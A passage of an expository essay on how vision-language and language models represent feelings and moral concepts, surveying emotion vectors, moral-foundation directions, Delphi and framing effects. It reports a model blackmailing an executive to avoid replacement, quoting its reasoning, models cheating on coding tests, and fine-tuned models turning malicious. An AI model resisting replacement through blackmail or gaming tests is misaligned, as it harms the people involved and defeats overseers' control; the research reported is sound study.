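A decoder can predict valence very well from pictures without people. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected ratings from Japanese adults for 1,544 photographs of places such as living rooms, restaurants, schools and derelict spaces, deliberately excluding pictures that contained people or text. A weighted sum of CLIP's features explained 86.5% of the variation in valence and 80.7% in arousal. Nobody in these pictures is hurting or helping anyone, so the decoder must have relied on things like a room's appearance and purpose.

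*The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* reports that colour and composition alone predict part of how people feel about a picture, so a system may not even need to recognise objects to make such predictions. The paper's Visual Valence Model learned from nearly 8,000 photographs, yet it predicted people's feelings about abstract paintings even better than their feelings about realistic images. When people saw photographs upside down for a tenth of a second, which made the content hard to recognise, their ratings moved closer to the model's predictions. A system that relied on colour and composition might rate an abduction on a sunny street as more pleasant than a rescue in the rain.

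Pictures of people are the ones in which somebody may be doing something right or wrong, but they were the hardest of the four kinds to predict in the survey by Conwell and colleagues. The correlation, averaged across valence, arousal and beauty, was 0.608 for people and 0.756 for landscapes.

### Asking a model how a picture feels

Developers of vision-language models can ask the model directly instead of fitting a decoder. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 such models on pictures from IAPS, NAPS and a newer set of AI-generated images. The better models also rated how strongly each picture would evoke a given feeling in an average person, answering 50 times per picture to roughly match the number of human raters.

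The models rated valence well, with average correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 with people's ratings on the two photographic sets. They were much worse at arousal, with a correlation of 0.52 on both sets, and they tended to overestimate how strongly people would react. On IAPS, their arousal ratings were off by about two points on a nine-point scale. People also agree less about arousal, but that explains only part of the gap. On the AI-generated images, the correlation between two halves of the human raters was 0.69 for arousal, while the models' average correlation with the human ratings was 0.44.

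Newer models had fewer of these problems. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested in a later round in March 2026, reached 0.74 for arousal on NAPS and 0.82 for surprise, compared with an average of 0.54 for surprise.

People often get angry when they think someone has behaved badly, so anger is closer to a moral verdict than fear of a snake or disgust at rotten food. The models' ratings of anger had an average correlation of 0.70 with people's on IAPS and 0.63 on NAPS, compared with 0.81 and 0.85 for disgust. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that anger depends on an assessment of the social situation, which a still picture rarely makes clear. The models did even worse when they had to name a picture's main emotion and the answer was anger, but this was the answer for only 22 of the 692 IAPS pictures and 7 of the 504 NAPS pictures, so those scores are not very informative.

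A model's good answers don't show how it arrives at them. To find out, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) intervened inside three models in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* For each of six emotions, they averaged a layer's activity over many examples, subtracted the average for all six emotions, and removed directions in which activity also varied for neutral examples. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

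The researchers added a vector to the model's activity while it processed a photograph of a face. In one model, Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by an average of 4.96, which typically makes that answer about 140 times as probable. On one set of faces, adding a vector changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of the images, but its answer about gender for only 2%. Removing all six directions made the model much worse at recognising emotions than removing six random directions did. These models therefore use the information, whereas neither Liu and colleagues nor Conwell and colleagues could establish that their original networks did.

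Vectors from written stories affected how models read faces about as strongly as vectors from images did, although the two kinds pointed in quite different directions (their cosine similarity was 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction). So a model may connect fear described in text with fear shown in images. This would help with the gripped child, whose fear is an ethically relevant feature. But the interventions tested how models read faces, and a frightened face does not show what caused the fear. Adding the fear vector also moved the model's answer from "safe" towards "dangerous". If a child's real expression has the same effect, both the abduction and the rescue will look dangerous, and the model will need other evidence to tell whether the danger is the adult or the bus.

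### What the brain combines

The human visual system seems to combine information about a picture's emotional significance with information about what it shows. Abdel-Ghaffar, Huth and colleagues (2024), in *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, scanned six people many times while they looked at 1,620 emotional pictures. They focused on the occipital-temporal cortex, a region that responds to faces, bodies, objects and places. They predicted activity at each small point in the brain from the kind of thing in the picture, the picture's valence and arousal, and combinations of these, such as "rotten food".

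This combined model predicted brain activity better than valence and arousal alone in all six people, and better than category alone in four of them. Adding valence and arousal helped more for living things than for lifeless ones. The researchers also asked other people to choose a suitable response to each picture, such as retreating from a snarling dog. A summary of the brain's combined tuning explained 40% of the variation in those choices, more than tuning to content or feeling alone. This makes sense, because a large bear and a diseased animal are both unpleasant but call for different kinds of avoidance. Six people is a small sample, though the researchers collected a lot of data from each.

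Researchers disagree about where the brain's emotional information comes from. Liu and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that the visual system can produce it on its own. Chen, Keil and Ding (2025), in *The Origin of Affect-specific Neural Representations of Emotional Scenes*, found evidence against this. They used features from vision networks to simulate activity in the early visual cortex, where the brain first processes an image. The simulated activity did not distinguish emotional scenes from neutral ones, although real brain activity does. The simulation has no feedback from emotional areas such as the amygdala, which may explain the difference. For faces, the simulation did distinguish emotional from neutral expressions. The two findings may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues found the strongest effects in deep layers, which correspond to later stages of vision.

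### Whose feelings?

Most of the figures so far concern a group's average feelings, which may be a poor guide to any one person's. When Conwell and colleagues fitted their decoders to individual raters, the average correlation for valence fell from 0.663 to 0.404. For beauty, individual correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.674, and people with unusual tastes were harder to predict. Nowicki and colleagues gave two models information about each rater, such as age, sex, country and mood, but this had only small and inconsistent effects.

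Ethics is often about someone whose reaction is not typical. Most people in an office may enjoy a joke about stammering, while the one colleague who stammers is humiliated. A system that predicts the average reaction will rate the joke as pleasant.

An average can also hide disagreement about what is happening. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 2,941 photographs for valence, arousal and moral wrongness. Crone and colleagues point out that some pictures could show either play-fighting or an assault. Suppose that half of the viewers see a cropped photograph of the gripped child as an abduction and give it 1 on a five-point moral scale, while the other half see a heroic rescue and give it 5. The average is 3, the same as for a photograph of a lamp post. A network that learned to predict 3 would match the average exactly but miss both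 interpretations. Crone and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers look at the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

Feelings also depend on what viewers already know. In *Description-based reappraisal regulate the emotion induced by erotic and neutral images* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2013), people saw pictures after either a positive or a neutral description, and rated them as more pleasant after the positive descriptions. A network that receives only the picture cannot predict this difference.

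### Unpleasant is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect prediction of valence would not be a moral judgement, although the two can look almost identical in the data. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, Shirai and Watanabe (2024) asked 1,555 people in Japan to rate short written episodes for valence and morality, both on nine-point scales. Across all the episodes, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.96, so predicting how pleasant people find things might seem enough to judge right and wrong.

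The correlation is so high largely because most of the episodes were about moral or immoral behaviour. The researchers also included misfortunes, bad events that did not involve other people.

| Kind of episode | Average valence | Average morality |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for someone | 7.41 | 7.63 |
| Treating people fairly | 6.98 | 7.26 |
| Good luck | 6.88 | 5.83 |
| Misfortune | 3.43 | 4.99 |
| Betraying a group | 2.94 | 3.26 |
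| Harming someone | 1.89 | 2.05 |

A system that copied the valence rating as its moral rating would be very accurate for moral and immoral episodes, with an average within 0.34 points of people's average for each of the ten kinds that Shirai and Watanabe tested. For misfortunes it would be off by 1.56 points, because people find them unpleasant but morally neutral. It would treat someone who has bad luck rather like someone who has done something wrong. A test of only good and bad deeds would not reveal this error.

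The gripped child reveals it in another way. Suppose that a viewer sees a single frame of each of these scenes, without the van or the bus:

| Scene | Likely feeling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger drags a screaming child towards a van | Unpleasant and stirring | Wrong |
| An adult drags a screaming child out of a bus's path | Unpleasant and stirring | Right |
| An abductor smiles and offers a child sweets | Pleasant and calm | Wrong |
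| A father smiles and offers his daughter sweets | Pleasant and calm | Fine |

If the first two frames have the same valence and arousal, any rule that bases its verdict on those two values alone must give both frames the same verdict. The last two frames cause the same problem. Adding layers to the network can't help, because the inputs are the same. A hidden layer solved the earlier puzzle about force and danger because the inputs there differed from case to case and only had to be combined properly.

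A viewer who sees the whole video may be horrified by the abduction and relieved by the rescue, so that valence matches the verdict. This valence can't replace an understanding of the scene, because the viewer feels relief only after noticing the bus and understanding what the adult was doing. A network that predicts this relief has to work out the same things first, or find a shortcut that happens to correlate with them.

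Feelings still matter to the verdict, because the worse the child's fear and pain, the greater the danger must be to justify the grip. Even a rescuer should not hurt the child more than necessary. To take the child's feelings into account, a system must know that the fear is the child's, what is causing it and what would happen if the adult let go. Crone and colleagues note that many people judge self-defence differently from an unprovoked attack even when the suffering is similar.

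Researchers could separate the two kinds of information by matching pictures of accidents with pictures of assaults that people find equally unpleasant and equally stirring, then trying to decode which ones people consider wrong. A decoder that detected only unpleasantness would do no better than chance on these pairs. The Socio-Moral Image Database is a good source of such pictures because it has separate ratings for valence, arousal and wrongness.

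## Do networks form moral concepts?

If a decoder could use a network's activity to tell assaults from equally unpleasant accidents, that would show that the activity distinguishes wrongs from misfortunes. It would not be enough to show that the network has moral concepts, because a system can sort things without having a concept of them. A vending machine sorts coins, for example, and nobody thinks it has the concept of money. Before asking whether networks have moral concepts, we need to know what a concept does besides sorting.

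The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, points out that perception, like concepts, sorts things and generalises to new samples. But people can also recombine concepts freely into new thoughts and reason with them. The table applies these requirements to two moral concepts.

| What the concept has to do | Betrayal | Cruelty |
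|---|---|---|
| Group cases that look different | An officer sells codes; a friend repeats a secret; a goalkeeper takes a bribe | A boy torments a cat; a jailer withholds a prisoner's letters |
| Combine with other concepts | A betrayal that nobody discovers; betraying a traitor | Thoughtless cruelty; a cruel kindness |
| Support inference | Someone had relied on the betrayer | Someone suffers, and the cruel person enjoys it or doesn't care |

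Philosophers call concepts such as betrayal and cruelty "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act a betrayal is saying that it broke a trust, and usually also criticising it. A system might learn only the description, in which case it could identify broken trust but wouldn't treat it as counting against the act. Or it might learn only the evaluation, and then it couldn't tell betrayal from cruelty, because both would just mean "bad". Someone who has the whole concept can also apply the description without the usual evaluation, for example by judging that a clerk who betrayed a murderous regime did the right thing.

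A system can sort conduct into moral categories without having much of a concept of them, as an early experiment shows. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) used a language model to turn short descriptions of conduct into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers to assign each description to a moral category. The best classifier was right about 66% of the time on 132 violations in five categories. But it put "A man leaves his family business to go work for their main competitor" under care instead of loyalty, and a man who cheats his family out of their money under fairness. Xie and colleagues suggest that words strongly tied to another category, such as "cheats", caused errors like these. The classifier also made mistakes with negation, and classed refusing service to a badly dressed customer as charitable.

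### Discarding what makes no difference

To group the officer with the goalkeeper, a network has to ignore most of its input about them. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies deep learning, explains how networks might do this. As Shea reports it, parts of a network's design and training filter out nuisance variation, the differences between inputs that don't matter to the task. Later layers can also reuse the result of an earlier step many times, so the network does more than store an answer for each input.

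A simple case shows how a layer can discard something. Suppose a filter looks for a vertical edge at four positions in a picture, and the next layer keeps only the largest response:

m = max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)

An edge at the second position might produce the responses 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the same edge at the fourth position might produce 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases m is 0.9, so a layer that receives only m gets no information about where the edge was. If later layers discard differences in size and angle in similar ways, very different pictures of a cat can produce similar activity.

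A network might form a category of betrayal in the same way, by discarding the codes, the secret and the bribe until little remained except that somebody had broken a trust. But nuisance variation is harder to identify in ethics. A cat's position in a picture never affects whether it is a cat. The date on which a friend repeats a secret usually doesn't affect whether this was a betrayal, but it matters a great deal if the secret had appeared in the newspaper the day before. If one layer had already discarded the date, later layers couldn't make the exception. A network for moral cases therefore has to keep many details available until it has computed which ones matter. Transformers are better suited to this than the example above, because each layer can draw again on the activity for every earlier word.

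### Dispositions and general reasoning

Shea focuses on the kind of computation that layers perform. A computational step is content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of the particular things its input and output represent. For example, the step from a certain arrangement of fur and whiskers to "cat" works because things that look like that usually are cats, and it is no help with a picture of a train. A step is non-content-specific if it works in the same way whatever the subject. From "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" we can infer that Abe flies, and the same pattern of inference works for meerkats.

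Shea argues that a basic deep network is mostly a large collection of content-specific dispositions. Buckner's filtering is a general procedure, but the weights it produces may still link particular features to particular answers. On Shea's view, human concepts take part in both content-specific and non-content-specific computation, and connect the two. For example, the concept of a dog that becomes active when someone sees Fido can also appear in an argument about all dogs.

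Moral thinking seems to need both trained dispositions and general reasoning. A teacher who sees one pupil jab another with a pencil recognises cruelty at once, and a well-trained disposition is ideal for that. But suppose a traveller learns that in a certain village, anyone who has shared salt with a guest must protect that guest. The traveller can immediately infer that a villager who shares salt with a stranger and then hands him to his enemies has betrayed him, even if no earlier example of betrayal involved salt. Consistency also requires general reasoning. If it was wrong for Anna to read Ben's letters, it was wrong for Ben to read Anna's unless the cases differed in some relevant way, and the same holds for any people and any act.

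Computation that relies on dispositions is fast, but a learner needs a great many examples to acquire them. General reasoning can start from a single statement, but the reasoner has to find the relevant facts among everything it knows. Shea leaves open how people do this.

Whether a given network can reason in the general way is an empirical question. Shea reports that some parts of transformers specialise in fairly general operations, such as finding the object of a sentence, whatever it is. Another network, which had a separate memory store, learned to identify who played a given role in a story even when the answer went against the patterns in its training. Since Shea wrote in 2021, language models have learned to write out their reasoning, and each written step can serve as an explicit memory for the next.

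### Moral categories inside language models

If language models have moral concepts, researchers should be able to find internal states that respond to the same moral feature in cases that look different. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a search for such states in two versions of each of seven models, a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further as an assistant. The moral categories came from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

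For each category, the researchers averaged a layer's activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios of other kinds. This gave one direction per category, including loyalty, which covers betrayal. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled. In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and category separated the relevant posts from a baseline of social conventions. Every combination scored above 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the separations may be slight. Loyalty was typically the weakest of the five categories. The directions came from tidy, invented scenarios but also worked on real posts, so they are not tied to one style of writing. The base models had also learned them before any training to behave well.

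When the researchers broke the activity down into finer features, the care direction in one Llama model split into clusters for physical suffering and emotional distress. Someone with the concept of cruelty needs to recognise both, since the boy causes physical suffering and the jailer causes emotional distress.

When the researchers pushed a model's activity along one of these directions, its agreement with questionnaire items about that category changed almost in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. Its answers about political views and general values also shifted, in ways that match how these attitudes correlate in people. This is some evidence of inferential connections, though the model may only have learned which opinions tend to occur together. A questionnaire also can't show what a model would do when it could gain from a betrayal.

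### Emotion concepts that change conduct

The evidence about conduct is better for emotion concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and computed an emotion vector for each word from the model's activity on the stories, much as Xing and colleagues did for six emotions.

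These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken all the pain away, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, although the user sounded equally happy in both versions.

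The vectors also show signs of combining with other information. When a text described two people feeling different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again and the other stayed low. The early layers responded similarly to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen almost to zero. Negation was one of the things the 2020 classifier failed to handle. No single vector stood for betrayal, however. Prompts about being betrayed or violated activated several emotion vectors, which makes sense because a betrayed person may be angry, sad and surprised.

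To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails showing that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The researchers used this version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting a vector scaled to 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

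| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it, both times at twice the strength used in the table. In one example with the vector added, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

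Pleasantness alone can't explain these effects, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. The model seems to contain something closer to the concept of desperation, including the knowledge that desperate people do things they would otherwise reject. But desperation is a psychological concept rather than a moral one, since it helps to predict who will do wrong but doesn't explain what makes the act wrong.

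### From bad car advice to bank robbery

The most striking evidence for a general moral distinction inside language models came from an unexpected result. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case about 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

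Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, money, mathematics and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for incorrect answers without showing it examples to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries very little information, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented.

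A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a model's tendency to give bad advice is s + c for cars and s + m for money, where s is common to both, c is specific to cars and m is specific to money. All three start at zero. Training on bad car advice raises s and c equally, because both contribute equally to the result. When the tendency to give bad car advice has risen by 4, s has risen by 2, so the tendency to give bad advice about money has also risen by 2, even though none of the training examples mentioned money.

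On the most ambitious reading, s is a general distinction between good and bad. The network would have learned from human writing that faulty advice about brakes and bank robbery belong together, although they have no words in common. This would meet the requirement to group cases that look different. But the calculation is the same whatever s stands for, and researchers have proposed several alternatives.

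### What the examples have in common

Wang and colleagues think the common element is a kind of character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that had learned to give bad answers.

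In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35% of the models' answers to a standard set of questions misaligned. Adding a single feature to an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B, without harmful training, raised the figure to 62%. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of another model, Gemma 2 9B, lowered the figure to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

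These results suggest several harmful characters rather than a single evil one. Of the three strongest features in Gemma 2, one produced dreams of world domination, another produced rigid pronouncements about how men and women should behave, and the third produced calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues also collected web pages that activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains. Training on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples therefore matters, perhaps because answering as a villain teaches a model more about its own role than reading about one does.

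If s were nothing but a scale from good to bad, we might expect all kinds of bad conduct to rise and fall together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked this by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If r is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it does afterwards, the shift is

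Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. The average shift was 0.43 for deception but only 0.04 for helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. For matched models trained on harmless answers, the average shift across all eight behaviours was close to zero.

The usual measure of emergent misalignment is a single rate, based on a model's answers to eight questions. This rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change, but it left 40.5% of the variation in the models' behaviour profiles unexplained. Some of that may come from using so few questions, although using 56 reduced the figure only to 35.8%. Domingues and colleagues also found that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. They suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached less of its unusual design, so this result is weak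 evidence about whether the model has the distinction.

Other researchers doubt that the effect reflects a deep change in the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment after about 40 examples and prevent its return. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the misalignment could return. They also found that a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour. They still reproduced the original effect, so their results cast more doubt on claims of easy recovery than on the effect itself.

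Neither general damage to the model nor the loss of its safety training explains this pattern well. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the harmful training reduced scores on ordinary ability tests by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. There is also some evidence that the pattern exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

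Language models probably have a general pattern shared across many kinds of bad conduct, along with several more specific patterns that resemble characters. The persona and good-bad readings are less opposed than they look, because to play a villain in conversations about cars, money and government, a model has to predict what a villain would do in each, and that takes a fairly general ability to distinguish bad acts. A model could instead rely on stock villains from fiction, such as bank robbers and would-be world rulers, but it would then be much worse at subtle wrongs, such as a friend's small betrayal.

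The grouping also seems too coarse in one respect. People distinguish a mechanic who gives bad advice by mistake from one who does so maliciously, yet training on wrong answers in mathematics was enough to make GPT-4o behave maliciously in many contexts. The model may not separate error from malice very well. Or it may treat thousands of wrong answers as evidence that the errors are deliberate, which would be reasonable.

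### Telling good from bad, and doing bad

None of these readings implies that a model with the distinction will behave well. Vetter and colleagues made Gemma 2 behave better by subtracting a feature, and made an aligned version of the model behave worse by adding the same feature. A representation of bad conduct can help a model avoid such conduct or produce it, depending on how the rest of the network uses it. Similarly, the insurance seller can use knowledge of what clients want to advise them honestly or to swindle them.

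In one run of the blackmail experiment with the "calm" vector subtracted, the model's written reasoning included the words "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The model correctly identified the act as blackmail, a word that both describes and condemns it, and still went ahead.

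## Do learned moral judgements hold up in new cases?

A model that recognises blackmail in a story about company emails might miss it in a story about a landlord and a tenant's visa. Whether it does depends on what it learned from earlier cases and on how the new case differs from them. Suppose a system has learned that it is wrong for a friend to repeat a secret for fun. It could then face at least four kinds of novelty:

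| What is new | Example | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of familiar features | The friend repeats the secret to prevent a suicide | It should change |
| Wording | The friend "passes on something told in confidence" for a laugh | It should stay the same |
| Medium | A comic strip shows the friend doing it | It should stay the same |
| Kind of case | A company trains a chatbot on a dead woman's private messages so that her family can talk to it | The system has to work it out |

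Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others. A system that handles the suicide case in writing may fail when given the same case as a drawing.

### Why a shortcut can pass the test

The 2026 *Nature* paper on moral competence, whose lead author is the philosopher Julia Haas and which Joshua May also worked on, includes a test case in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child (OKdiario, *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*). The son would be the child's father and also, genetically, its half-brother. This resembles incest on the surface, but no relatives have sex, so the moral considerations are different. A model that treats this case like incest may only be reacting to words it associates with something forbidden.

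A model could learn such a shortcut if it fits most of the training cases. Suppose that 200 of these cases mention both close relatives and reproduction, and that people condemned the conduct in 196 of them. A system that always condemns this combination would match their judgement in 98% of these cases. Learning about coercion and abuse of trust, which explain why incest is usually wrong, would correct only the other four, so training would do little to make the system learn about them. Testing it on cases held back from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because about 98% of those with this combination will fit the shortcut too.

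Some people object to such arrangements because they could confuse the child, so a model that condemns the donation may not have used the shortcut. Researchers could check by replacing the donor with a stranger whose donation could confuse the child just as much, or by keeping the donor and removing words such as "father" and "son" from the description.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to teach a network everyday morality from examples is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Most of the people who made them were educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. About 1.5 million of the judgements came from a single earlier dataset about everyday situations. The researchers started with a language model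 already trained to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowledge of electric shocks.

Delphi handled many new combinations well. It judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong, so mentioning a child did not by itself change the verdict. It rated throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi judged ignoring a call from the boss bad, even "during workdays", but justifiable when in a meeting.

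Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples it had not been trained on, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers conclude that general training doesn't give language models enough moral sense and that the models need explicit moral teaching.

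The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Delphi was trained on more than a million judgements from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The older GPT-3 scored only 60.2% without examples but 82.8% when its prompt included some. A few examples can't teach much morality, so much of that improvement probably came from showing the model what kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that the underlying model already contained most of the necessary knowledge.

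Delphi also did better after training on a mixture of bare acts and acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than after training on bare acts alone (89.7% against 87.1%), even though the set of bare acts was seven times larger. We would expect this if a learner has to see context change some verdicts before it can predict how context will change others.

The public then tested Delphi much harder by typing in whatever they liked, and had sent more than four million queries by the time of a 2022 revision of the original paper. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Delphi also judged that spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, and objected only at $15 billion. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to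 tick three boxes before asking anything. Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts, and could treat being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light.

Delphi could fail in these ways and still reach 92.8% accuracy because the held-back examples resembled the training examples, while the public's questions often did not. The more cautious 2025 version of the paper describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, and says that it has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. Jiang and colleagues now recommend combining learning from cases with general principles that correct the prejudices of the people who judged the cases. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that principles and judgements should each be adjusted to fit the other.

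### The same question in different words

Albrecht and colleagues showed in 2022 that rewording a case could reverse a language model's moral judgement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that, in dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes fail, models' choices shifted even when the options were just labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder looked for more systematic effects in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025 under a slightly different title. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. In moral dilemmas, they had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting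 (omission bias). A second study with 490 people found the omission bias again, and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" regardless of the question.

A tendency to say "no" can reverse a model's advice when a question is reworded. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to tell a patient's wife that the patient has a dangerous infection. A model that tends to say "no" will lean towards silence if asked "Should the doctor tell her?" and towards telling her if asked "Should the doctor keep quiet?" It might recommend telling her 30% of the time when asked the first question and 60% of the time when asked the second, a difference due entirely to the wording.

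The models' preference for answering "no" is a more serious bias than their omission bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* points out that people have an omission bias too, though a weaker one. Some philosophers would defend it because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. People did not share the models' preference for "no", and it is hard to imagine a defence of it. GPT-4o did not show this preference, which suggests that language models don't have to have it. The models tested are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may have different biases.

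Sensitivity to format can also make a model look worse than it is. Twelve frontier models scored low when RIET Lab tested them on applying a moral principle to a situation. Follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the task's framing caused much of the problem, rather than an inability to reason.

### From text to pictures

A model that gives consistent answers in writing may still judge differently when it sees a picture. To test this, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates dilemmas as both text and pictures. It has 23 basic dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one group of people to save another, or whether to break a fair procedure out of loyalty. Each has eight versions, because the program can change whether the agent harms someone directly,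 whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. The program can also change the characters' age, species, profession and other attributes. It draws the scenes in the style of a sandbox video game.

This produced 84,240 samples in three groups:

| What varies | Samples |
|---|---|
| How many people the act saves and how many it sacrifices | 2,105 |
| One attribute of the characters at a time | 71,895 |
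| Numbers, race, gender and profession together, in a trolley problem | 10,240 |

The researchers gave six vision-language models the dilemmas in three forms. In text mode, a model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a picture with the dilemma printed in it. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied the printed text, then answered using only what it had written. If a model answers differently in caption and text modes, the extra detail in the caption may be responsible. If its answers differ between caption and image modes, the researchers attribute the difference to visual processing.

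Several models were much less sensitive to the number of lives at stake when they saw a dilemma as an image than when they read it as text. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when acting would sacrifice ten lives for every one saved to 0.6 when it would save ten for every one sacrificed. In image mode, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted in text mode, with a probability near 0.1, but almost always acted in image mode.

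Other moral considerations also lost their influence. The researchers measured how much a feature of a dilemma changes the odds of acting, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model acts. A feature with effect β multiplies these odds by e^β, so a feature with a negative β makes the model less likely to act.

| Feature | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent harms someone as a means | LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
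| The agent benefits from acting | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Having to use someone as a means reduced LLaMA's odds of acting by about a third in text mode but made almost no difference in image mode. A personal benefit slightly lowered LLaVA's odds of acting in text mode but raised them by 58% in image mode.

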